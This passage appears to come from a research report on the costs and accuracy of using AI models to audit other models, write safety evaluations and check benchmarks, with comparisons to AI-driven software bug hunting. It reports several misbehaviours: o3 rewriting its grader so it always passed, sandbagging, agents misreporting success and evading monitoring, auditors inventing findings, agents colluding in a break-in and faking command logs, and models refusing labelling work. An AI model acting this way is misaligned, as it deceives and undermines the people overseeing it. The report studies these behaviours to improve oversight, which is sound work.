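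With the false-positive rate set at 5 per cent, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats to get a passing score. All the auditors spotted a case in which OpenAI's o3 edited the function that graded its work so that every submission would pass. The strongest auditors also caught around 80 per cent of the *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure is weaker evidence because most of those cases came from instructing a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its written reasoning, and a model that sandbags of its own accord may leave different traces.

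Two of the most capable candidates, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, were left out because they refused to label the transcripts with METR's original prompt. Hall and Thompson suspect that a reworded prompt would have worked, but they kept the original so that their results would be comparable with METR's.

Nearly all transcripts in real use are harmless, so even a 5 per cent false-positive rate produces many false alarms. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. She found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2 per cent of sessions, and of agents evading monitoring in a similar share.

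Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 sessions, of which 200 contain the misbehaviour. If it catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, it raises 160 real flags and 490 false ones, so about three-quarters of the flags are wrong. At ten minutes a transcript, a person would need about 108 hours to check all 650 flags and find the 160 real cases. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6 per cent.

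Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate of this kind does not require anyone to sort the flags, because a tester can subtract the expected errors. If the auditor catches a share t of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags a share e of the harmless ones, the true share of bad transcripts is

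(share flagged − e)/(t − e)

In the example, the auditor flags 6.5 per cent of sessions. With t = 0.80 and e = 0.05, the formula recovers the correct 2 per cent. But the estimate is sensitive to e when the behaviour is rare. The same flag rate gives an estimate of 3.3 per cent if the tester assumes e is 4 per cent, and 0.7 per cent if the tester assumes it is 6 per cent. Estimating e to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless transcripts that people have checked. So the method works well for common misbehaviour but needs a lot of labelled data for rare misbehaviour.

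How a tester puts the question also affects the judge's accuracy. Petri's default judge scores a transcript on all its scales in one call. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 audit transcripts by hand and found that a judge asked about one scale per call matched their labels better. All 65 had already been flagged for signs that the target suspected a test, so the comparison provides little evidence of what either judge misses in unflagged transcripts.

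Separate calls make the judge reread the transcript each time. In the earlier example of a 30,000-token audit, 38 calls would mean reading 1.14 million tokens. If the transcript comes before the question in the prompt, the provider can cache it and charge a tenth of the normal price for each reread. The reading then costs as much as about 141,000 uncached tokens, still twice what the auditor's own rereading cost with caching. As a compromise, Ahlqvist and colleagues used separate calls for the two scales they most needed to trust and kept the default judge for the overall score for concerning behaviour, which summarises the other scores from the same call. They also averaged the scores of two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

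### Auditors that invent findings

The auditor itself causes some false flags. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors by trial and error to investigate target models. They first tried two simple rewards: Petri's score for concerning behaviour, on ordinary commercial models, and a yes-or-no reward, on targets whose system prompt contained a hidden behaviour. Both failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established.

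They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario and reward the better one. This reward was harder to exploit, but the auditor still needed to practise on harmless targets to keep its false positives low. In the best version, half of the training used harmless targets. After three passes through the training data, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. Training can therefore lower the high f that the invented example gave the cheap model, though the tester has to pay for it.

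Keeping only an untrained auditor's most alarming results can cause the same drift. Testers can guard against this by running the whole process on models known to be harmless and counting the accusations. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did this with Anthropic's pre-release audit. One person, working with an automated auditing agent, examined models that included three trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and accused neither harmless model.

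Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-flag rate, since a process that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both one time in four. The saboteurs were also easy cases in one respect, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide what they were doing.

### Merging many investigations

Open-ended audits pose a different checking problem, because an investigator that looks for a hidden goal usually finishes with a theory that the tester has to check. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a game to practise this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed would please *reward models*, the automated scorers that developers use in training. The model had learned from invented documents that these scorers had 52 strange preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, and it had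 also learned to hide its goal. Four teams of human researchers then tried to discover what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI investigator that could chat with the target, search its training data and examine its internal workings. Under realistic conditions, a single investigator solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis and sometimes lost track of its work over a long investigation. Running many investigators in parallel and having an outer agent merge their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

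Each investigator starts afresh, so if one settles on a false lead, the others are not affected. The outer agent can then compare their leads. Giving one investigator more thinking or more turns might not have the same effect, because the extra work would build on the same early mistake.

Merging can miss correct answers, however. All the investigators start from the same point with the same target, so it is reasonable to treat their attempts as independent. If each attempt has a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75 per cent of the time. If the outer agent had more than four reports to work from, it must sometimes have failed to pick out a right answer that was in the reports.

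A merged system of ten investigators would therefore be poor value if inference were the only cost. If a run costs 10 dollars and the outer agent's own cost is negligible, a solved game costs 77 dollars with single runs and 238 with merged ones. But somebody also has to test each theory. If every investigation ends in a theory, then p + f = 1 and the checking formula becomes (c + v)/p. When testing a theory takes 200 dollars of a researcher's time, a solved game costs about 1,600 dollars with single runs and about 700 with merged ones. With these figures, merging is cheaper once a check costs more than about three times as much as a run.

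The 42 per cent may also overstate how well the system would do elsewhere. Anthropic developed and tested its agents on the same game, and it warns that the results may be unrepresentative, although it took steps against overfitting. The target's flaw was artificial, and outside testers rarely have the tools that mattered most, which were for searching training data and examining the model's internals. AuditBench is a broader test, with 56 altered models. Anthropic released it because the field had no standard way to compare investigators.

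Anthropic built two more agents in the same project. One writes evaluations on request. The other works breadth first, holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel without being told what to look for. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but it did so by producing many potentially concerning transcripts for a person to review. Reviewing 100 transcripts at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours for every model tested. The breadth-first agent also leaves people to combine its runs into one theory, which the outer agent did for the investigators.

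### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks found a way to communicate with one another and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to work out what had happened. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, with access to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

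The team was too small to read so much, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the analysis. The team used about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI also raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million.

The main method was twelve sweeps. In each, the model read every transcript in chunks and looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive humans. It listed the relevant moments, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated examples and a random sample of the rest, searched some transcripts further, and wrote up their conclusions. People read selected extracts.

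The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve sweeps, the team did not have time to read and use much of the final write-up, and more inference would not have helped. When reviewers can check only R flagged outputs, they confirm R × p/(p + f) failures, however many outputs are waiting. With the invented models from earlier, 100 checks confirm about 9 failures from the cheap model or 83 from the strong one. A tester who is short of reviewers should use spare inference to make the flags more accurate.

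METR calls its analysis agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched the transcripts for anything interesting made many unsupported claims, though it also found some good examples.

The model also made subtler errors because it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One hacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second agent running the same model to review the case, it showed the same bias. It suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved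 the change.

How narrow the question was also mattered, much as it did for Ahlqvist and colleagues' judge. An early sweep for deception missed agents that had faked the recorded output of their commands. The team came across examples in follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering alone, which led to at least 96 successful cases.

METR also could not rule out that its analysis agents were lying. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were themselves running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team worried that reading about collusion might encourage it. The team noticed no specific lie but was not confident that it would have. Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether auditors favour models from their own developer. Until that is known, using a judge model from another company is a sensible precaution where one is available.

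The team thinks better prompts could have prevented some of the errors, and that a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. But it also thinks people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

The delegated work was most trustworthy where the team could compare it with a known answer. To test whether its transcripts were complete, the team had an agent search for the authors of 100 random messages from the board. The agent found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, a similar search had found the authors of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack, which showed that most of the relevant activity was missing.

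The team checked its reconstructed timeline in the same way. It hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours, with a median error of 12 seconds. These were the easier cases, since known times tend to cluster, and a few estimates elsewhere may be wrong by hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. The team had no known answers for checking the agents' motives, where it relied on extracts that GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen and often on summaries the model had written.

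## Writing evaluations with models

A harmful reply that an attacker finds is evidence about one target. A good test scenario can run on every target a team has, and again on later models, so each run bears only part of the cost of writing it. For S scenarios and T targets, the total cost is

S × (w + T × r)

where w is the cost of writing a scenario and r is the cost of running it once, including the judge's verdict. Writing adds only w/T to each run, so an expensive writer is easier to justify as the number of targets grows.

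### Bloom's four stages

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe an open-source tool from Anthropic that writes evaluations. Petri explores a target broadly, while Bloom measures how often a single behaviour occurs. The researcher supplies a description of the behaviour and, optionally, some example transcripts. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples, then writes an account of the behaviour and how it might appear. Later stages reuse this text, which keeps them on task and makes refusals less likely.
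2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
3. Rollout: the auditor acts out each scenario with the target, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools.
4. Judgment: the judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. Another model call then summarises the whole suite.

The main result is the *elicitation rate*, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, using Claude Opus 4.1 for all four stages. They ran three suites of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in all.

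The original Bloom normally writes new scenarios on every run, so it doesn't save inference by reusing them. A later version built on Petri saves them as files that a tester can edit and run on any number of targets. In the examples in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the scenarios and acts as auditor, while the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 is the judge. Sonnet writes the scenarios only once per suite, and each conversation runs for up to 15 turns by default.

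### A hundred scenarios on ten targets

The table estimates the cost of each role for 100 scenarios and ten targets. The strong model is priced at Anthropic's May 2026 list rates for Claude Opus 4.7, which are $5 per million input tokens, $25 for output, $0.50 for rereading cached text and $6.25 for storing it. The cheap model costs one-eleventh as much. The writer produces 3,000 tokens per scenario, including its reasoning, and reads 100,000 tokens in total. Every conversation runs for 15 turns of 1,000 tokens, half of them written by the auditor, and the judge writes 1,000 tokens per transcript. The table excludes the cost of the targets' replies.

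| Role | How often it works | Strong model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario writer | once per suite | $8 | $0.70 |
| Auditor | 15,000 turns | $328 | $30 |
| Judge | 1,000 transcripts | $100 | $9 |

With a strong auditor and judge, the suite costs $436 with the strong writer and about $429 with the cheap one. Each unusable scenario wastes about $4.30 on ten runs, so the strong writer recovers its extra cost if it produces two more usable scenarios out of 100. With only one target, it would need to produce about 17 more.

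The same figures help to decide between running old scenarios again and writing new ones. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Scores barely moved for scenarios that nearly always or almost never drew out the behaviour, and varied a lot for those in between. If the aim is to estimate a target's average score as precisely as possible, the best number of runs per scenario is

R = √[(w / (T × r)) × (variance between repeats / variance between scenarios)]

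Here writing a scenario costs 8 cents (w) and running it once costs $4.30 (T × r), so the best number of runs per scenario, R, exceeds 1 only if the variance between repeats is more than 50 times the variance between scenarios. Money is nearly always better spent on new scenarios than on repeats. If a person also spends $10 worth of time reviewing each scenario, and the two variances are equal, R rises to about 1.5.

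### Which choices change the results

The auditor is the largest cost, but a cheaper one may produce different results. Gupta and colleagues had Opus 4.1 write 50 scenarios for each of three planted behaviours, then gave the same scenarios to four auditors. Opus 4.1 was best at separating altered models from normal ones. One altered model was supposed to grow steadily more cheerful during a conversation. It scored about 6 points higher than the normal model with the other auditors, but only about 1 point higher with GPT-5. *BLOOM-WILT*, a study of four small targets, found a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interchangeable as auditors, so the choice of auditor may matter less when the targets are weak.

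Judges varied widely in how well they agreed with human scores. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judges using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. Opus 4.1 reached 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.75. Anthropic's announcement of Bloom gives 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. With so few transcripts, the true figure for Opus could be from about 0.74 to 0.92. The comparison also favours Claude, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that Claude models made.

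Asking the same judge again helped only with some models. When each judge scored 50 transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, so more verdicts from it would add almost nothing. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially without extended reasoning. Averaging several of them would remove some of that noise, but not errors that a judge makes every time.

The researchers also tested whether Bloom's settings changed how four Claude models ranked on self-preferential bias, in which a model that is supposed to judge neutrally favours its own work. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same order and close to 0 if the rankings show no overall agreement.

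| Setting varied | Values tried | Kendall's W | Average W for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example transcripts | 0 to 4 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Maximum conversation length | 1, 2, 5 and 10 turns | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning effort of Bloom's own models | four levels | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The rankings were consistent mainly in that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased model under nearly every setting, though Anthropic's announcement describes them as largely consistent. If one of four models always comes last and the other three fall in random order, W averages about 0.7. The W values for examples and conversation length are no higher than that, so they give no evidence of a stable order among the other three models.

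Changing the reasoning effort altered the ranking of models the most. Random rankings would agree at least as well as those from the four effort levels about one time in five. W was below 0.6, which is impossible if one model comes last, without ties, at all four levels, so even Sonnet 4.5 must have tied for last or ranked higher at least once. A tester should therefore keep the auditor's and judge's effort settings the same for every model in a comparison, and treat small differences between models with caution.

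One example transcript raised elicitation rates, and further similar ones added little. Longer conversations tended to lower the rates, because the target had time to back away from a biased first answer. For this behaviour, the shortest conversations used the least compute and also elicited it most often, though eliciting sabotage and self-preservation takes longer conversations.

### What the writer contributes

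Gupta and colleagues asked four models for 100 single-question scenarios on political bias and got noticeably different tests. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote the most with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 the most with a conservative one. Claude and Grok tended to write questions asking for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi tended to write questions about policy. A target model that is biased only on loaded questions could look neutral in GPT-5's suite.

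The evidence on the writing model's reasoning effort is mixed. According to the report's main text, reasoning effort had no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but the appendix describes an almost perfect political balance when the researchers switched extended thinking off. At least in this test, more reasoning did not improve the balance.

Bloom can also write many scenarios from a few ideas. With its diversity setting at 0.2, a 50-scenario suite contains ten separate ideas, each with four small variations. The variations behaved much like repeated runs, scoring similarly when the original idea clearly worked or clearly failed. Fifty such runs therefore provide less information than runs of 50 separate ideas, and they save only a few dollars on writing.

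Giving a model better source material can improve the evaluations it writes more than switching to a stronger model. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for reward hacking, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, while the rate of hacking did not change significantly. A team can collect these materials once and reuse them, as with the scenarios.

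### Testing the tests

A suite that does not measure its intended behaviour wastes every run. One way to check a suite is to run it on a model with the behaviour planted and on a normal model. Anthropic did this with evaluations written by its agent, which designs, codes, runs and analyses a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. The evaluations distinguished the two kinds of model in 88 per cent of runs.

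The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so a second attempt with the same agent will often fail too, and the money is better spent on a different agent or a person. If the failures were spread at random, two attempts at the same evaluation would both fail only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

Bloom passed a similar test for nine of ten planted behaviours, using 50 conversations per model, and did about as well without example transcripts. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the normal model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. The test was fairly easy, though, because Bloom wrote its scenarios from the same description that the researchers had put in the altered model's system prompt. The result therefore doesn't show whether Bloom would catch a form of the behaviour that the description leaves out.

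This check takes 100 conversations and costs about $43 at the prices in the worked example, not counting the cost of the targets' own replies. That is a tenth of the cost of running the full suite on ten targets.

### Paying models to check each item

Models can also look for faults in individual test items. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 each task's instructions, reference answer and grading code and asked it to report flaws. This cost about $0.60 per task on average, ranging from $0.40 to $0.80 across six benchmarks. At those rates, checking a 500-task benchmark would cost $200 to $400.

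The auditor found a major flaw, such as missing information or a grader that rejects correct answers, in 25.7 per cent of tasks across 168 benchmarks. The rate was highest, at 42.2 per cent, for safety and alignment benchmarks. People checked 56 of the major findings and judged 73 per cent fully right and 91 per cent at least partly right. That sample came from 12 widely used benchmarks, so the auditor's accuracy may differ on safety tests.

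The auditor flagged flaws in 1 of 48 tasks in one safety benchmark and 115 of 116 in another. When nearly every task is flagged, the cause is probably something the tasks share, such as the grader, and auditing ten of them for about $6 should be enough to find it.

At $0.60 each, checking the 100 scenarios in the worked example would cost $60, more than seven times as much as writing them. Catching 14 unusable scenarios would save that much in wasted runs. This estimate is only a guide, because Wang and colleagues audited tasks with verifiable answers, which most Bloom scenarios lack.

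### Five models against one

In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether several models find more errors than one. They used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had corrected 24 separate errors. Each model read each task's instructions, solution, grading and set-up in a single call, without seeing the corrections.

| Auditor | Errors matched exactly | Errors matched at least partly | Findings to check | Cost |
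|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 23 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 14 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 21 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 19 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 14 | 58 | $3.64 |
| All five, findings pooled | 20 | 23 | 383 | $14.38 |

Opus was the best single model, but pooling the results of all five found seven more errors for another $8.40. Wang and colleagues tested their own tool, which let Opus 4.6 inspect the files over several steps, on the same tasks with the same marking scheme. It matched 15 errors, for about $30 if each task cost the usual $0.60. On these tasks, adding the other four models was better value than having the strongest one do more work.

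Tu and colleagues did not run one model five times, so some of the gain may come from having five tries rather than five different models. But the models reported different kinds of errors. Only GPT-5.4 reported graders that were biased towards one solution, and the two Claude models made 30 of the 36 reports of uncontrolled randomness. Repeated runs of one model would probably miss the same kinds of errors. A tester could run Gemini 3.0 Flash 11 times for the price of one Opus pass, and it would be useful to know how many of the same errors those runs would find.

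Model strength mattered more on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific programming tasks. Opus found 10 of 12 confirmed errors, each of the others found 7, and all five together found 11. This comparison is less independent, because the 12 errors came from Tu and colleagues' own audits.

Pooling also adds checking work. The researchers took under an hour to sort the 272 findings that matched no expert correction, or at most 13 seconds each. At $60 an hour, that is about 22 cents per finding. Including this cost, Opus alone finds an error for about $1.60, while each of the seven extra errors found by pooling costs about $11. In the worked example, a bad scenario wastes only $4.30 in runs, which is less than the cost of finding an extra error. The extra errors are therefore worth finding mainly because a faulty item also distorts the scores of all ten targets.

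Keeping only the findings that several models agree on reduces the checking but loses most of the benefit. Fifteen errors were found by at least two models and 11 by at least three, fewer than Opus found alone.

Mixing models is even cheaper for writing scenarios, because splitting 100 scenarios between several strong models costs about the same as having one write them all. Gupta and colleagues did not test a mixed set, but their political questions suggest that one would cover a wider range.

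## Equal-cost comparisons from software bug finding

Researchers who use models to find security flaws in software face the same budget question, and they often publish the dollar cost of each real flaw they find. They can do this because a computer can check each reported flaw. The model can attach a small program that should trigger the flaw, and anyone can run that program on a clean machine to see whether the software crashes.

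Checking reported bugs can be almost fully automatic. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 components of Windows. The models filed 334 reports, and a program reran each report's trigger on four fresh virtual machines. A judge model then compared the crashes with the written explanation, merged duplicates and rated severity. The result was 248 findings, 28 duplicates and 58 rejected reports, and people had to correct only 10 of the 334 verdicts. With this setup, the cost of a check in the formula for cost per confirmed failure is little more than computer time and a model call.

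Some studies count unconfirmed bug reports, and others credit only findings that match a list of known flaws.

### What carries over to testing models

The arithmetic of cost per failure carries over. Mixing models, guiding them and filtering out false flags should also matter in both fields.

The way software bugs are confirmed is harder to apply to AI safety testing. A crash can confirm a bug, but no equivalent signal shows that a model has flattered a user or misreported its work, so a judge or a person has to decide and can be wrong. Some tests of AI agents have results that are nearly as easy to confirm as a crash. In Kurakin and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments, for example, the agent either made a particular tool call or did not.

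Software also cannot suspect that it is being tested and behave better, as the target models in Petri audits may. A tester can list every file in a program and show each one to a model, but cannot list every conversation a target model might have. Several of the cheap methods below need such a list, so their results apply best to safety work that has one, such as searching a fixed set of transcripts or checking the items in a benchmark.

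### Repeated runs of a cheap model

The strongest evidence for making many cheap model calls comes from a narrow checking task. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from IBM Research that turns past security fixes into rules. The system uses these rules to list suspicious places in a program, without any model calls, and then has a model check whether each one is a real flaw. For an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, it listed 8,115 places.

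The researchers ran OpenAI's small gpt-5-mini on the whole list ten times and several other models once each. The five-run figure below comes from their estimate that five runs find 85.7 per cent of what ten runs find.

| Model | Runs | Distinct findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 1 (average) | 134 | $161 |
| gpt-5-mini | 5 | about 208 | about $805 |
| gpt-5-mini | 10 | 243 | about $1,610 |
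| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1 | 125 | $71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 121 | $869 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 127 | $900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 36 | $575 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 8 | $330 |

A single gpt-5-mini run reported 78 per cent of the places that GPT-5.5 reported. Two gpt-5-mini runs overlapped by 79 per cent, so adding a GPT-5.5 run gave roughly the same benefit as adding another gpt-5-mini run, at 5.6 times the price. Ten gpt-5-mini runs covered 97 to 99 per cent of what each of the stronger GPT models found, but cost nearly twice as much as one GPT-5.5 run. Comparing five runs with one is fairer. For roughly the same money, five gpt-5-mini runs produced about 208 findings, compared with 127 from one GPT-5.5 run.

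Nobody ran code to confirm the Pillow findings, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have missed most of the flaws, or it may have been the only model that rejected the false ones. Of the 243 places that gpt-5-mini reported, 55 appeared in only one of ten runs, and those are the most likely to be mistakes. Wu and colleagues did test findings from 14 other projects. Of 2,125 findings, 644 showed the expected fault when the code ran, and the system rejected 1,099. Another 808 were still waiting for a test.

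Repeated runs also helped only with flaws on the list. Developers later fixed 21 security flaws in that version of Pillow, but only five were among the 8,115 listed places. A typical run reported one of the five, and ten runs together reported four. The model never saw the other 16, so p was zero for them regardless of the number of runs.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tests repeated searches for known flaws. The researchers work for AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding security flaws, and they used 95 published flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered. Ten cheap models each searched the files containing these flaws four times. A judge gave credit only if a report described the same flaw, with the same cause and effect.

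The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws in four passes. Going from one pass to four added between 12 and 20 flaws per model, but spreading the passes over several models found more. One pass from each of the four best models found 68 on average. Twelve passes split among three of the cheaper models found 70 for $66, or about $0.94 per flaw, while Luna's four passes cost $128, or about $1.97 per flaw.

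The study tested no frontier models as searchers, so it cannot show whether one would have done better for the same money. It also gave the models the right files and used only flaws that an AI system had already found. Even so, the ten models together missed 11 flaws in their main runs. Nine of those were in C programs, where the evidence for a flaw is often outside the file.

The benchmark measures only how many known flaws a model finds, but Simecek and colleagues also counted the reports a reviewer would have to read. After several rounds of filtering by the same cheap models, three to four distinct reports remained for each known flaw found. Filtering the reports accounted for most of the total cost.

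Detailed instructions can make up for a weaker model. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) studies flaws that let code corrupt memory even though the Rust programming language treats it as safe. When told in detail what to look for, an open model found about as many previously unpublished flaws as a closed one, at $0.17 per flaw compared with $0.67 for the closed model. Without the instructions, the closed model tended to do better, and three runs of the open model had no unpublished flaw in common.

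The program around the model can matter just as much. Wu and colleagues also compared whole systems on wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 flaws that its developers later fixed. Their own system with gpt-5-mini found 33, and OpenAI's security scanner with GPT-5.5 found 22. Two other systems found 15 and 3, a fivefold difference, though both used Claude Opus 4.8. Each system ran with its default settings, so this was not an equal-cost test.

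### The average bug and the next bug

A more expensive model may find bugs that a cheaper one misses, so the average cost per bug is not enough to decide which model to buy. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers for this comparison. The researchers tested Gondar, a system that combines model-driven agents with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of generated inputs. The test set was 54 known flaws in Java projects, and a flaw counted only if Gondar produced an input that set off an automatic detector. The costs below include $98 of ordinary computing for the fuzzer.

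| Model | Flaws triggered, of 54 | Total cost | Average cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open) | 29 | $148 | $5.11 |
| GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $6.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26 | $208 | $7.98 |
| GLM-5 (open) | 35 | $392 | $11.21 |
| GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 | $66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the lowest average cost per flaw. GLM-5 triggers six more flaws for an extra $244, or about $41 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggers six more than GLM-5 for another $2,659, or about $443 each, which is about six times Gemini's average of $74 per flaw. A team willing to pay $100 for another flaw should therefore choose GLM-5, and one willing to pay $1,000 should choose Gemini.

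About 20 runs with GPT-OSS-120B would have cost the same as Gemini's run. Fleischer and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how many of the missing flaws more runs would have triggered. All the models together triggered 43 of the 54 flaws, only two more than Gemini alone.

More computing didn't help without a better method. The fuzzer on its own triggered 8 flaws for $98 and still triggered 8 with 33 times as much computing. The remaining flaws were like the p = 0 cases in the earlier crossover example, because the fuzzer couldn't trigger them at any budget the researchers tried.

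### When the stronger model is the better buy

Kim and colleagues' Windows study is the clearest evidence for using stronger models. The models received only compiled components, without source code or hints about where to look. Each could write up to 3 million tokens per component. The table shows how many bugs each model found across all 12 components, and how many of those came from the last million tokens per component. The last column shows the bugs' value at the highest rewards Microsoft offers for reports of that severity.

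| Model | Unique bugs | Found in last million tokens | Cost | Cost per bug | Estimated reward value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 43 | $4,318 | $37 | $296,500 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 14 | $9,788 | $175 | $160,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 1 | $4,120 | $165 | $57,500 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 2 | $208 | $11 | $68,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 8 | $2,478 | $165 | $30,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $5,020 | $386 | $38,000 |
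| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 0 | $92 | $23 | $11,000 |

GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 cost almost the same, but Sol found 4.6 times as many bugs. DeepSeek's bugs were the cheapest at $11 each. Together they were worth more than Grok's, and finding them cost a twentieth as much in total. Sol found 97 more bugs than DeepSeek, at about $42 for each extra bug, well below Microsoft's smallest reward of $500. Sol was therefore the better purchase for anyone who wants as many Windows bugs as possible, even though its average cost per bug was higher than DeepSeek's.

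GLM 5.3 is an open model, but it cost more to run than Sol. A model with a low price per token can still cost more overall if it uses enough input and output tokens.

The value of a longer run also depended on the model. Grok kept filing reports in its last million tokens, but only one of those 12 reports was a new bug. Sol found 43 new bugs in its last million tokens, nearly twice as many as in the million before. Stopping every model when Grok had nearly run out of new bugs would have missed more than a third of Sol's bugs.

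The weaker models found few bugs even though they had often opened the code that contained them. The 248 findings trace back to 154 functions, which are named blocks of code, and according to the logs, each model had opened between 47 and 89 per cent of them. GLM 5.3 had opened 113 but reported a bug in only 13. Across all campaigns, the number of functions a model opened had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found. Similarly, auditors in AuditBench saw the evidence for a hidden behaviour and did not recognise it. Extra coverage by a cheap model adds little if the model doesn't recognise the bugs in the code it reads.

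Kim and colleagues did not test whether repeating DeepSeek's search would have closed the gap. Sol's budget would have paid for about 20 repeats. However, Sol found at least one bug in each of the 12 components, including the six where DeepSeek found none.

The same model's cost per success can vary widely between tasks. GLM-5 cost $11 per flaw inside Gondar, which breaks the search into small steps and uses a fuzzer for part of the work. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) sets longer tasks, and on those involving V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, GLM-5 cost more than $450 per success. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 cost $19.23 per success and Claude Code $71.58. The open models had the lowest cost per attempt but solved fewer than 4 per cent of the tasks.

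The open models also tended to quit early. Only 4.6 per cent of their runs used the full 90 minutes, compared with 23.3 per cent for the closed models, so raising the time limit on each run would have done little for them.

### More expensive models and higher effort

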